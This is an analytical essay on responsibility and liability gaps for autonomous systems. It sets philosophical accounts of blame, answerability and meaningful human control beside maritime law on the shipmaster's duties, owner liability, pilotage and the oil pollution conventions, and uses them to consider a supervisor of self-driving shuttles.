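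The comparison persuades partly because the driver with epilepsy seems to have taken a bad risk. The company in the mirror accident took a risk that many people would consider sensible, since its buses hurt fewer people than human drivers do. A surgeon also knows that some of her patients will die on the operating table, and we do not blame her for each death. Lauwaert and Oimann could reply that responsibility, as they define it, only makes a person a candidate for blame or punishment. That reply is consistent, but it leaves open Matthias's question of whether anybody deserves the blame. They also concede that a gap is possible where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

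Nyholm reports an argument by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that everyone who uses a self-driving car imposes the same small risk on others, so blaming only those whose cars hit someone would be blaming them for bad luck. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would make all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. They also think it unfair to rely on the user to prevent crashes, because crashes will be too rare for people to stay attentive enough to take over.

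Lauwaert and Oimann doubt that it would be so bad if nobody was to blame for an accident. They argue that one purpose of blame is prevention, and if an engineer can correct the software, the accident will not happen again whether or not anybody is blamed. Another purpose is to affirm that the victim mattered, which a funeral also does. The argument about prevention is reasonable, although somebody has to make the engineer do the work. The argument about funerals is less convincing, because a funeral shows that the dead person was valuable, but relatives often want somebody to acknowledge that the death was wrong. Nobody can honestly give them that acknowledgement if nobody did anything wrong.

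### Who is vulnerable to blame

Vallor and Vierkant believe that both sides have misidentified the problem. People often do not know why they acted as they did, and hunger, bias and other influences affect their choices without their noticing. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that some of the experiments behind this claim are disputed, but if even part of it is true, humans regularly fall short on knowledge and control too. We still hold one another responsible, and Vallor and Vierkant justify this by its effects on future behavior, since anger, shame and apology teach people to take more care. This only works on someone who can feel the anger and has something to lose.

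Vallor and Vierkant compare two misdiagnoses that leave a patient permanently disabled. In one, a clinician examined the patient and cannot explain, even afterwards, why she missed the disease. She must still answer to him, and his distress may make her more careful. In the other, an autonomous system made the diagnosis, and the only medical professional occasionally checks samples of its results as part of a team of engineers and data scientists. None of them has met the patient or has an obvious duty to face him. Vallor and Vierkant call this missing relationship a vulnerability gap. They argue that a doctor who had built and deployed the system alone would plainly have to answer to the patient, even though she understood the diagnosis no better than the team did.

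The examples do not quite show that knowledge and control are irrelevant. The clinician could have ordered another test, and the doctor who built the system could have decided not to use it, so both had more control than a team member who checks samples. The examples are better evidence that someone can be *answerable* for a harm without being to blame for it. Vallor and Vierkant themselves say that whether the clinician deserves blame depends on further facts.

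Their other example is closer to the shuttle supervisor's situation. Airlines now automate so much that the agent at the desk can often do nothing for a stranded passenger except confirm what is on the screen. The agent feels the passenger's anger, though both know she had almost nothing to do with the cancelled flight. She is vulnerable to blame, but blaming her improves nothing because she cannot change what caused the problem. Vallor and Vierkant consider this a moral injury to the agent as well. A company that puts a supervisor in front of the injured cyclist without giving her any say over staffing or software gives the cyclist someone to blame but leaves the vulnerability gap open.

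### When the law makes the wrong party pay

The legal version of the debate has also moved beyond the case in which nobody is liable. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, point out that the law often leaves a loss with the victim, and rightly so. Nobody owes compensation to a man struck by lightning. They speak of a liability gap when the legal result does not match moral responsibility, and they distinguish four types:

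- Nobody is liable. A self-learning drone swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft, crashes and injures a person on the ground. The operator could not influence the manoeuvre, and the manufacturer can say that the drone did what it was built to do.
- The wrong party is liable, typically the human operator nearest to the machine.
- Several parties could be liable, and each escapes by blaming the others.
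- Several legal systems could apply, and each party shelters behind the one that suits it best.

The drone example is the only one in which nobody is a candidate for legal responsibility. The list covers possible outcomes, so it does not show how often courts reach each one. Still, it describes the original shuttle accident better than the idea of a legal vacuum does. Under English law, the cyclist could try to sue the supervisor, the company and the manufacturer, but he would have difficulty proving his case against any of them while each blamed the others.

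Custers and colleagues propose overlapping liability. They argue that the makers, deployers and users of a complex technology develop it together, so they should share liability. The law would presume each of them liable unless they proved that they had no control at all, and each would pay in proportion to their control. An engineer who notices a danger but cannot remove it would be responsible only for reporting it. Custers and colleagues would also add fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty and care that a guardian owes a ward. They saw the European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove causation, as a step in this direction. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

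Under this proposal, a human overseer such as the shuttle supervisor would owe the cyclist a share unless the law exempted employees, because she had a stop button and so could not prove that she had no control. The cyclist might also have to collect shares from several parties, one of whom might be bankrupt. Custers and colleagues mention in passing that a rule can prevent gaps by assigning liability to one class of parties by default, as the Montreal Convention does with airlines for injuries to passengers. Such a rule leaves less room for fine judgments about who deserves to pay, but the injured person knows whom to sue.

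### Accepting blame in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that when no one deserves blame for what a military robot does, someone could volunteer to take responsibility. A person of sufficiently high military or political standing would accept responsibility for whatever the robots did, even if nothing else connected that person to the harm. They call this a "blank check". *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) extends the proposal to all autonomous robots. Under this version, nobody may switch on such a robot until someone has publicly vouched for it.

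Champagne and Tonkens use two stories to defend the idea that a person can accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. In one, a robot that a stranger activated kills several people, and a mob blames you for it. In the other, you activated the robot yourself, after publicly promising to answer for anything it did. The blame seems much fairer in the second story, although you could not foresee or control the killings in either. Champagne and Tonkens attribute the difference to your having accepted the blame voluntarily and before anyone knew the outcome. Choosing somebody after the event is scapegoating, and naming somebody beforehand without consent is "framing". They also expect the arrangement to deter the use of such robots, since a general who would personally face punishment may decide to leave the robot switched off.

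In his 2022 reply, as Champagne and Tonkens report it, Maximilian Kiener agrees that people can take on responsibility by declaring it, but denies that they can take on blame in this way. Blame is fitting only where there is fault, and a declaration does not put a faultless person at fault. She can still take on answerability, a duty to respond to those who suffered harm. Kiener thinks that she can do so before or after the accident, provided that she took part in developing or using the system, because otherwise she would have nothing meaningful to say to the victims.

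Champagne and Tonkens answer that the person who vouched for the robot bears some fault. Without her promise, the robot would never have run and the harm would not have happened. They call this "consensually-accepted indirect fault" and think it is enough when no other kind of fault is available. They are wary of relying on volunteers who come forward afterwards, because there may be none and because punishing someone for a disaster she had no part in is unjust even if she asks for it.

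Kiener has the stronger argument, because it is much harder to see how a promise could transfer guilt than how it could transfer a debt. An example from Champagne and Tonkens, who take the other side, helps to show this. They say that people already vouch for others, as when parents guarantee a grown child's mortgage. If the child stops paying, the bank can collect from the parents, but nobody thinks the parents themselves have behaved badly or would send them to prison.

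Champagne and Tonkens allow that by taking a job with well-defined duties, someone may accept answerability for a robot's harms. A general can refuse to sign this blank check, but a shuttle supervisor who needs the wages may find the same promise deep in her contract, and her signature would be weak evidence that she chose to bear the blame. The 2015 version of the proposal avoided this problem because it was limited to people of high standing. Champagne and Tonkens intend the blank check only for truly autonomous machines. Where a person has real control over a machine, they regard it as a complicated tool and apply the ordinary rules of responsibility.

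### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Goetze's proposal can be seen as an account of what answerability involves and who owes it. At a family dinner, a small child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents are not to blame, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they merely scolded the child, as a diner at the next table might, we would think they had not understood what it is to be a parent. Goetze calls their connection to the child's behaviour *moral entanglement*. It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins, as it is here because the parents' past choices helped to form the child.

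He argues that software developers are entangled with their systems in the same way. They choose the training data, decide what the system should aim for and judge when it is ready, so their intentions remain part of whatever it does later. Although they may not deserve blame for a harm, they should respond much as a guilty person would, by apologising, offering compensation where possible, explaining what happened and changing the system. Commanders and politicians who put an autonomous weapon to use have similar duties. The entanglement is stronger the more important the connection is to a person's identity, and a weak entanglement gives the person a reason to take responsibility but not an obligation.

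This last part is the least satisfactory, because it seems to imply that a programmer who regards her work as just a job owes the cyclist less than a colleague who lives for it. It is difficult to see why the cyclist should accept that. Champagne and Tonkens object to a similar argument about parents for a different reason. Everybody knows who a teenager's parents are, but a robot has none, so it is unclear which of many people should accept responsibility.

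Entanglement seems to describe the position of a blameless overseer. Goetze borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would be disturbed if the driver felt no worse than a passer-by did. The supervisor who pressed the button half a second too late is similar. She may want to tell the cyclist what she saw and say she is sorry, and he may want to hear it. The company's lawyers would probably advise her to keep quiet until they have settled the claim, which is one practical reason to separate her explanation from the question of who pays.

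### Meaningful human control

In the proposals so far, somebody takes responsibility after an accident or in expectation of one. The theory of meaningful human control is instead about how to build and run a system so that someone is responsible from the start. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that humans must keep such control but nobody had worked out what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for it, called tracking and tracing.

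**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes partly from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but it was looking at the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. Given a husky in the snow, it would have answered "wolf". For the shuttle, tracking would require at least the following:

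- If a cyclist were in its path, the shuttle would register the cyclist and brake.
- If no cyclist were there, it would not register one.
- If the people whose reasons count changed their minds, for instance by requiring more space between buses and bicycles, its driving would change accordingly.

Perfect reliability is not necessary, but someone has to decide how much is enough for the purpose. The relevant people can be designers or legislators rather than operators, so a system may be under meaningful human control while nobody is steering it. A system under such control may still do something terrible. For example, if a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers to gain a military advantage, the weapon tracks her reasons and she is culpable.

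**Tracing** requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think that using it safely is the commanders' business, and the commanders know that they are responsible but overestimate the weapon, then no one person understands both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap in this case, although nobody meant any harm.

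This could happen at the shuttle company. The engineers might know that the software is slow to register cyclists beside a bus stop but assume that a supervisor will catch the problem. The supervisor might know that people will blame her for a collision but believe that the software will alert her in time. A clause in her contract making her responsible would not change either assumption. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that even a strict legal duty is not enough if the person lacks the training and experience to feel that the system's actions are her own. They recommend better training and licensing, and sometimes a change to the surroundings, such as lanes that separate automated vehicles from cyclists.

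They also consider the person who finds out too late that she cannot do her job. A pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he should in an emergency. If he neglects this and then cannot avoid a collision, he is responsible because he missed the check, just as a drunk driver is responsible because he decided to drink. But the pilot depends on engineers and inspectors, and they are responsible if the fault is theirs. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible. For the shuttle supervisor, this would mean at least telling her how quickly the buses stop and what the software tends to miss.

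Meaningful human control is the most practical of these proposals because a company can act on it before anyone gets hurt, but it cannot guarantee that someone will be to blame for every accident. The engineer in the mirror accident may have understood the software perfectly, known that people would hold her responsible, and accepted a small remaining risk for good reasons. The system would then be traceable to her, but she would not deserve blame. In their later work on driving, Santoni de Sio and colleagues write of *reducing* responsibility gaps, which is a more defensible aim than eliminating them.

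### Which gaps an owner's payment would close

Suppose a statute requires the shuttle company to carry insurance and to compensate everyone its buses injure, regardless of fault. The statute closes the liability gap in which nobody pays, since the cyclist is compensated even when the cause was a mirror that no one could have foreseen. It also stops the wrong party from paying, provided that neither the cyclist nor the company can recover the money from the supervisor. This is fair even if the company doesn't deserve blame, because the company benefits from the buses and, as Custers and colleagues note, those who benefit from an activity can be asked to bear its costs.

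Payment does not close the culpability gap. Goetze says that strict liability "solves the wrong problem", because it requires no judgment about who behaved badly. Vallor and Vierkant imagine an autonomous vehicle that drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, and doubt that a corporate fine would satisfy anyone's sense of justice. John Danaher calls the unsatisfied wish to punish somebody a "retribution gap", and Nyholm expects many people to think that compulsory insurance would not fill it. A prosecutor might try to fill it by charging the supervisor.

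The gaps in moral and public accountability would also remain. An insurer can settle a claim without anyone finding out why the bus turned, and a quick settlement may prevent the lawsuit that would have revealed the reason. The active responsibility and semantic gaps might narrow indirectly if the cost of accidents persuaded the company to hire more supervisors and the manufacturer to improve its specifications, but the payment itself would not make anyone able to watch six buses. The vulnerability gap would remain because a cyclist who deals only with an insurer's claims department still doesn't face anyone who can answer for what happened.

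## The shipmaster in maritime law: the master's duties and the owner's liability

Merchant shipping has long had an arrangement like the one just imagined for the shuttle company. The master, or captain, has the duties, and the owner and its insurers usually pay. The master's protection is less consistent than this suggests, and depends a good deal on who suffered the loss.

Baughen (2019) notes in *Who is the Master Now?* that no international convention defines the word "master". Some national laws define it, such as the British Merchant Shipping Act 1995, under which the master is anyone, other than a pilot, who has "command or charge" of a ship.

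### The master's duties

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea places its obligations on states rather than directly on masters. Under Article 94, the flag state (the country whose flag a ship flies) must ensure that each ship is in the charge of a master and officers with appropriate qualifications, particularly in seamanship, navigation, communications and marine engineering. An owner's appointment alone is therefore not enough to make someone a master. The flag state must also require the master and officers to know and observe the international rules on safety, collisions and pollution.

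Article 98 requires states to make their ships' masters help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, go to the rescue of people in distress as fast as possible, and assist the other ship after a collision. A master need not put the ship, crew or passengers in serious danger to do this. The duty applies even if the master did not cause the emergency, whereas English law places no such duty on a passer-by ashore.

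*SOLAS Chapter V*, the navigation chapter of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, places the same duty directly on the master. A master who receives a distress signal and is able to help must proceed "with all speed". A master who decides not to go must record the reason in the ship's log-book. This is a simple form of answerability, because others can examine the reason even when it is a good one, such as another ship being much closer.

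The same chapter gives the master an unusual degree of independence from the employer. Under its 2002 text, neither the owner, the charterer (a customer who hires the ship), nor anyone else may prevent or restrict a decision that is necessary, in the master's professional judgement, for safe navigation and protection of the marine environment. A later wording, which the website shipinspection.eu quotes, replaces safe navigation with "safety of life at sea". Both versions rely on the master's judgement, so a charterer who wants the cargo in Rotterdam by Friday may not stop the master from waiting out a storm that the master thinks is too dangerous.

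A master who misuses this freedom can cost the owner money. In *The Hill Harmony* (2000), a master who had met heavy weather on the short northern route across the Pacific took a longer southern route on later voyages, against the charterer's orders. Arbitrators found no good reason for the detour, since many other ships had used the northern route safely. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the owner had breached its contract with the charterer, and the owner lost the hire for the extra days.

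The *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (1993), from the United Nations shipping agency, the IMO, brought the master's authority into each company's own procedures. The company's safety management system should state clearly that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility" to make decisions about safety and pollution prevention, and to ask the company for help. Section 5 also lists the master's routine tasks, which are to carry out the company's safety policy, motivate the crew to follow it, give clear orders, check that people meet the requirements, and report weaknesses in the system to managers ashore.

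In return, the company should ensure under section 6 that the master is properly qualified, knows the safety system and has the support needed to perform the duties safely. This is close to Porter and colleagues' requirement that a responsibility be achievable. Section 4 adds a designated person ashore who monitors each ship's safety and has direct access to the highest level of management. Carey (2017), in *All Hands off Deck?*, traces this provision partly to the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, whose owners had failed to give the officers clear orders about their duties. The Code began as a recommendation, but governments later made it compulsory through the SOLAS convention.

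It is harder to establish how freely masters use their authority. A master who hopes for another contract may hesitate to turn back when the company wants the ship to continue. The International Group of P&I Clubs, an association of shipowners' insurers, has produced *Using the Master's Overriding Authority*, a learning aid for discussion among crews. Its existence suggests that the insurers do not expect a sentence in a safety manual to be enough to get masters to use their authority.

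### Rule 2 and the limits of following the rules

Ships also have traffic rules, the international collision regulations of 1972. Under Rule 2, nothing in the regulations exonerates the vessel, its owner, its master or its crew from the consequences of neglecting the rules or any precaution that good seamanship or the special circumstances require (North of England P&I Association, *Rule 2*, 2016, a leaflet for seafarers that reprints the rule). Rule 2 also recognises that a ship may have to break a rule to avoid immediate danger. The same provision on exoneration applies on American inland waters (Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility (Rule 2)*, 2013).

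Rule 2 prevents a master from excusing carelessness on the ground that the owner will compensate everyone, and an owner from using the fact that the master was steering as an excuse. The rule does not specify who has to pay or how much, and whether either is liable for a loss depends on other law. Carey notes that breaking a collision rule creates liability for a collision only if the breach was negligent.

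Stephen Lushington, the English judge who did most to develop collision law in the nineteenth century, held that a master must break a collision rule when he sees, almost with certainty, that obeying it will cause a collision and breaking it will avoid one. The courts make some allowance for the master's situation. In *The Tasmania* (1890), Lord Herschell said that a master had been bound to depart from the rule and use his best judgement, but that anyone assessing his conduct must remember that the other ship's gross negligence had suddenly put him in that difficulty.

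In Britain, breaching the collision rules is a crime even if no collision results. Under the *Merchant Shipping (Distress Signals and Prevention of Collisions) Regulations 1996*, the owner, the master and anyone else responsible for the vessel's conduct at the time are each guilty of an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine.

### When a pilot is on board

A pilot is a local expert who boards a ship to guide it through a harbour, river or canal. In many ports, the law requires ships to take one. The pilot normally gives the orders for steering and speed, but the master remains in command, which is why the British definition of "master" excludes pilots. Under the international standards for watchkeeping, a pilot's presence does not relieve the master or the officer on watch of their duties for the ship's safety. The Panama Canal is an exception, because the pilot there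 takes control of the ship's navigation and movement.

The master therefore has to supervise someone who knows the harbour better. Good practice is to tell the pilot how the ship handles, agree on a plan, have the officers check the ship's position independently, and intervene if the pilot is plainly leading the ship into danger. It is difficult to decide when to intervene, because overruling the pilot too early may cause an accident, and waiting for certainty may leave the master unable to prevent one. In Baum and Laux's terms, the master is on the loop, because the ship follows the pilot's orders unless the master objects.

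Until the early twentieth century, English law excused the shipowner if a compulsory pilot caused the damage, because the owner had not chosen the pilot. Under the Pilotage Act 1987, compulsory pilotage does not affect the liability of the owner or the master, while an authorised pilot's own liability cannot exceed £1,000 plus the pilotage charge for the voyage. If a pilot's careless order sends a ship through a jetty, the pilot loses a modest sum and the owner may owe the port millions. The law deliberately makes owners pay for the mistakes of pilots they did not choose and could not refuse, largely because owners have insurance and pilots could never pay.

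### How the owner came to pay

Under the Roman *actio exercitoria*, people who dealt with a ship's master could sue the *exercitor*, who ran the ship, took its profits and was often its owner. If a master bought timber for repairs or agreed to carry a merchant's wine, the *exercitor* was liable for the whole debt, provided the deal was within the business for which he had appointed the master. The jurist Ulpian, in a passage that survives in Justinian's *Digest*, justified this on the ground that people who meet a master in port often have no time to find out who he is.

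The master could be a free man or a slave. A merchant could not bring an ordinary lawsuit against a slave, so the action was valuable when the master was one. The Roman action is an imperfect ancestor of the modern arrangement because it concerned contracts rather than accidents. Other actions covered theft and damage by the crew. The action also did not release a free master from the debt. Ulpian says that the creditor could sue either the master or the *exercitor*.

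Carey (2023), in *Contractual and Tortious Maritime Liability Regimes and the Introduction of Autonomous Vessels*, describes a collision rule from the Rôles d'Oléron, a collection of sea laws from around 1150. If a moving ship struck one at anchor, the two sides shared the damage equally, and the master and crew of the moving ship had to swear on the Gospels that they had not done it on purpose. Splitting the cost was meant to discourage people from leaving a rotten old ship in the path of a better one. Under the later Laws of Wisby, if the master and crew refused to swear, their side was liable for all the damage. The master was thus expected to account for the collision, and the division of the cost depended partly on whether he did.

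By the nineteenth century, English judges were explicitly distinguishing the master's fault from the owner's liability. Lushington warned in 1841 that masters of steamships who ignored a new steering rule would be guilty of unseamanlike conduct, and that "their owners will be responsible for the consequences". Modern collision law is similar. As Carey explains, a court first identifies the people whose fault caused the collision and then decides whether the owner is vicariously liable for them. The owner is normally liable for an employed master, but is liable for an independent contractor only if it chose the contractor carelessly.

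If both ships were at fault in a collision, each owner pays for the other's damage in proportion to their own ship's fault. Suppose a supertanker is 80% to blame for hitting a fishing boat, and the damage is $1 million to the tanker and $100,000 to the boat. The tanker's owner owes $80,000, while the boat's owner owes $200,000, although the boat was only 20% to blame. The owners and their insurers pay these sums, even though the masters' mistakes determine the percentages.

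Cargo is a large exception. The Hague-Visby Rules, which govern many international contracts for carriage by sea, excuse the carrier from liability for cargo damage caused by negligence in navigating or managing the ship. If a master carelessly runs aground and seawater ruins a shipment of coffee, the coffee's owner may recover nothing from the shipowner and have to claim on its own cargo insurance. The exception does not cover carelessness in looking after the cargo itself. Nor does it protect a shipowner that failed to take proper care to provide a competent crew, because a ship with an incompetent crew is unseaworthy. Carey mentions that courts now dislike this defence, understandably, because it treats the master's error as a reason for the employer *not* to pay. It is tolerable mainly because cargo owners, unlike an injured cyclist, are usually businesses that can insure their goods.

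### Mutual insurance and limits on liability

Most shipowners insure their liabilities to others through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, whose members insure one another. Each owner pays contributions, and the club can ask all its members for more if claims are higher than expected, so members have a financial interest in one another's safety. Under traditional English terms, the policy on the ship itself pays three quarters of the owner's liability for damaging another vessel in a collision, and the club pays the rest.

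Insurance of this kind primarily protects the owner. Many clubs have a rule that they reimburse a member only after the member has paid the victim. If the owner goes bankrupt first, a victim with a valid claim may receive nothing. The House of Lords upheld such a rule in *The Fanti* and *The Padre Island* (1990). For some kinds of harm, including oil pollution, treaties avoid this problem by requiring insurance and letting victims claim directly from the insurer.

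Under a 1976 convention on maritime claims, which many states apply in an amended version, an owner can also cap its total liability for most claims from one incident at an amount that depends on the ship's tonnage. The master can use the same cap, because the convention extends it to anyone for whose neglect the owner is responsible. Claims against the owner and the master count towards a single total, so suing both does not raise the cap. The cap does not protect a person whose personal act or omission caused the loss, if that person intended such loss or acted recklessly and knew that it would probably result. A reckless master can therefore lose the protection while the owner keeps it.

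American law gives masters less protection. The United States has not joined the 1976 convention, and its own limitation statute, dating from 1851, protects shipowners but does not change the liability of masters and crew members.

Capping the owner's liability makes the risk easier to insure, and defenders of the cap have long argued that few people would invest in ships without it. If the damage exceeds the cap, the claimants share the capped amount and bear the rest of the loss themselves, even if the master was plainly careless. Making the owner pay instead of the master therefore closes the liability gap only up to the cap.

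### The 1992 oil pollution convention

The Civil Liability Convention of 1992, the treaty on oil spills from tankers, separates the master's duties from liability most clearly. Its text is in *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), published by the IOPC Funds, the international bodies that pay compensation when the shipowner's money runs out. The ship's registered owner is strictly liable for pollution damage, so a fishing village does not have to prove that the master misread a chart or that the company trained him badly. The owner escapes liability only in a few cases, such as an act of war, an exceptional and irresistible natural event, or damage that a third party caused entirely and on purpose.

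A ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk as cargo must have insurance or another financial guarantee up to the owner's liability limit. Victims can claim directly from the insurer.

The limit depends on gross tonnage, which measures a ship's internal volume rather than its weight. For a ship of up to 5,000 tons it is 4.51 million special drawing rights (SDR), a unit that the International Monetary Fund calculates from major currencies and that is worth somewhat more than a US dollar. Each further ton adds 631 SDR. For a tanker of 50,000 tons, the calculation is:

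4,510,000 + 631 × (50,000 − 5,000) = 4,510,000 + 28,395,000 = **32,905,000 SDR**

The liability limit rises with the ship's tonnage to a maximum of 89.77 million SDR, reached at about 140,000 tons. The owner loses the right to limit its liability only through its own intentional or knowingly reckless conduct.

A large spill can easily cause more than 33 million SDR of damage, so a second layer of money comes from the oil trade. The 1992 Fund collects contributions from companies and others that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. It raises the total available for one incident to 203 million SDR, including the owner's share. States can also join a Supplementary Fund, which raises the total to 750 million. If the 50,000-ton tanker runs aground off a state that belongs to both funds, the bill divides as follows, in millions of SDR:

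| Proven damage | Owner and insurer | 1992 Fund | Supplementary Fund | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 32.9 | 117.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 32.9 | 170.1 | 97 | 0 |
| 900 | 32.9 | 170.1 | 547 | 150 |

The master pays nothing in any of these cases, even if ordinary carelessness caused the grounding. Article III bars claims for pollution damage, whether under the convention "or otherwise", against the owner's employees and agents, the crew, the pilot, charterers, managers, operators and salvors. This is called channelling because it directs the claims to the owner. The words "or otherwise" prevent a victim from suing the master for negligence under national law instead.

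The bar does not apply to a person whose own conduct led to the damage and who either meant to cause it or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that such damage would probably result". This is a higher threshold than gross negligence, which is enough to expose a German official to a claim from the state. If Hart's drunken captain commanded a tanker, getting drunk every night would be reckless in the everyday sense. To sue him, however, the victims would also have to show that he knew pollution would probably result, and a captain who had been drunk on twenty earlier voyages without an accident might not have known this.

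By 2025 the IOPC Funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about $1 billion in compensation, and they describe the regime as highly successful. The system pays on a substantial scale, but the figures do not measure whether masters take as much care as they would if they could lose their savings. The convention does not stop prosecutors from charging a master over a spill.

Shipping law does not always protect the crew like this. A separate 2001 convention on pollution from ships' own engine fuel makes shipowners strictly liable and requires insurance for larger ships, but it has no equivalent bar on claims against the crew. A master whose cargo ship leaks fuel oil may therefore face a claim that the master of a laden tanker would not.

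### Suing the master personally

At common law, the master remains personally liable for negligence even when the owner is vicariously liable, so the victim can sue both. Claimants seldom sue the master, because the owner has far more money and an insurer. They have more reason to sue the master when something protects the owner.

The best-known example of a passenger suing the master personally is *Adler v Dickson*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1954. Mrs Adler was boarding the P&O liner *Himalaya* in port when the gangway came adrift, and she fell about five metres to the quay and was seriously injured. Her ticket freed the company from liability, as tickets then could, so she sued the master and the boatswain for negligence instead. They argued that the clause protected them too, but the court disagreed because the ticket was a contract between Mrs Adler and the company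 and did not purport to protect its employees, who therefore remained exposed to personal liability.

Carriers responded by rewriting their contracts. A "Himalaya clause", named after the ship, extends the carrier's exemptions and limits to its employees and often to contractors such as the stevedores who unload the ship. In *The Eurymedon* (1974), the Privy Council allowed stevedores who had damaged a drilling machine to rely on such a clause. For cargo claims, the Hague-Visby Rules now give the carrier's employees the same defences as the carrier. The owner of the ruined coffee may therefore get no compensation from either the shipowner or the master.

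A Himalaya clause works only against people who have agreed to the contract or taken over rights under it. If a cargo ship runs down a yacht, the yacht's owner has made no such agreement and can sue the master for negligence. The limitation convention may cap the master's liability, but even the capped amount could be far more than a master earns in a lifetime. In practice, the master is protected because the yacht's owner would rather sue a company with insurance, but this protection is much weaker than a legal bar.

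An owner who pays the victim may also try to recover the money from the master. The oil pollution convention bars victims' claims against the master but expressly preserves any right of recourse the owner has against third parties. Whether a master counts as a third party, and whether the owner has such a right at all, depends on national law and the contract of employment. English law has allowed this kind of recovery on land. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver carelessly reversed into his own father, who was working with him. The employer's insurer compensated the father and then sued the son in the employer's name, and the House of Lords held that the money could be recovered from him. British insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims against employees except in cases such as collusion or wilful misconduct.

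## From shipmaster to machine supervisor: the analogy and its limits

Under the oil pollution convention, one person commands a dangerous vessel and somebody else pays for the ordinary damage. Whether the law could treat the shuttle supervisor in the same way depends on how much she has in common with a master. Set out as an argument, the comparison runs roughly like this:

1. A master commands a ship and crew that nobody can fully control.
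2. International rules and the owner's manuals fix the master's tasks before the voyage.
3. The master has enough authority to perform them.
4. The owner, who profits from the voyage, pays for ordinary damage, usually through an insurer.
5. The supervisor of a machine is in a similar position to the master.
6. The law can therefore give her serious duties without making her pay for ordinary damage.

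"Ordinary" excludes harm she causes on purpose or recklessly. The argument also covers only compensation, so it leaves open whether a prosecutor may charge her.

Parts of this argument appear in work on autonomous ships. In a paper for the IMO's legal committee, Comité Maritime International (2024), an association of maritime lawyers, expects that someone who operates a ship from ashore would in most cases have a similar status to a conventional master or officer on watch. The shipowner would be vicariously liable for that person's negligence. Ross Macfarlane, whom Andrews (2024), in *Accountability in an autonomous era*, interviewed, says that responsibility for an accident at sea "always comes back to the master", but for vessels with no captain aboard he suggests looking to aviation instead. Both are talking about ships. The shuttle supervisor compares with a master as follows:

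| | Merchant ship | Shuttle control room | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person commands | Officers, crew and sometimes a pilot | Driving software on six buses | Partial: a sailor can be at fault, but software cannot |
| Tasks fixed in advance | Safety conventions, collision rules, the company's safety manual | Written instructions, contract, traffic rules | Good, though her instructions do not rank her tasks |
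| Authority | Can delay or divert the ship against the owner's wishes | Can stop a bus, but cannot keep the fleet in the depot or reduce the number of buses she watches | Weak |
| Preparation | Years at sea and a state certificate | Whatever training the company or a statute requires | Varies |
| Time to act | Usually minutes | About four seconds | Weak |
| Who profits | The shipowner | The shuttle company and the manufacturer | Good |
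| Who pays for ordinary damage | The owner and its insurers, often up to a cap | Depends on the country | Varies |

### When nobody has done wrong

Suppose a helmsman carelessly turns the wheel the wrong way and the ship hits a yacht. The owner is vicariously liable, even if the master was asleep and had left a competent officer on watch. If navigation software makes the same turn and causes the same collision, there may be no wrong for which the owner could be vicariously liable, because software cannot be negligent.

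Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, lists three elements of vicarious liability in the common law: a civil wrong, committed by the defendant's employee, in the course of employment. Courts can interpret the last element broadly. In *Ira S. Bushey* (1968), a drunken US coastguardsman turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock for no apparent reason, and the ship inside fell against the dock. Although he was hardly doing his job, the government had to pay because drunken sailors crossing a dock are a typical risk of running ships. But however broadly a court interprets "in the course of employment", the doctrine still requires a human employee who committed the wrong.

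Huberman points out the odd result that a bus company pays if one of its drivers carelessly turns across a cycle lane, but might avoid paying for the same turn by replacing the driver with software.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, confirmed the difficulty for English law in a July 2026 statement on harm from AI. The statement is not binding, but courts are likely to consider it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does, because an AI is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee's negligent misuse of AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* lists failing to supervise or verify outputs among the Taskforce's examples of negligence.

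The company is vicariously liable for the shuttle supervisor's carelessness but not for the software's errors, so the cyclist's lawyer has a good reason to accuse her even if the cyclist only wants the company's money. Someone whose yacht has been hit by a conventional ship also has to find a person at fault, but can look among lookouts, officers and engineers, whereas the supervisor is the only person in the control room.

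The Taskforce identifies another route to liability through "non-delegable" duties. Whoever owes such a duty remains liable however carefully they hand the work to somebody else. The Taskforce's examples are a hospital's duty to treat patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. The cyclist is neither a patient nor an employee of the shuttle company, so he would find it harder to rely on such a duty.

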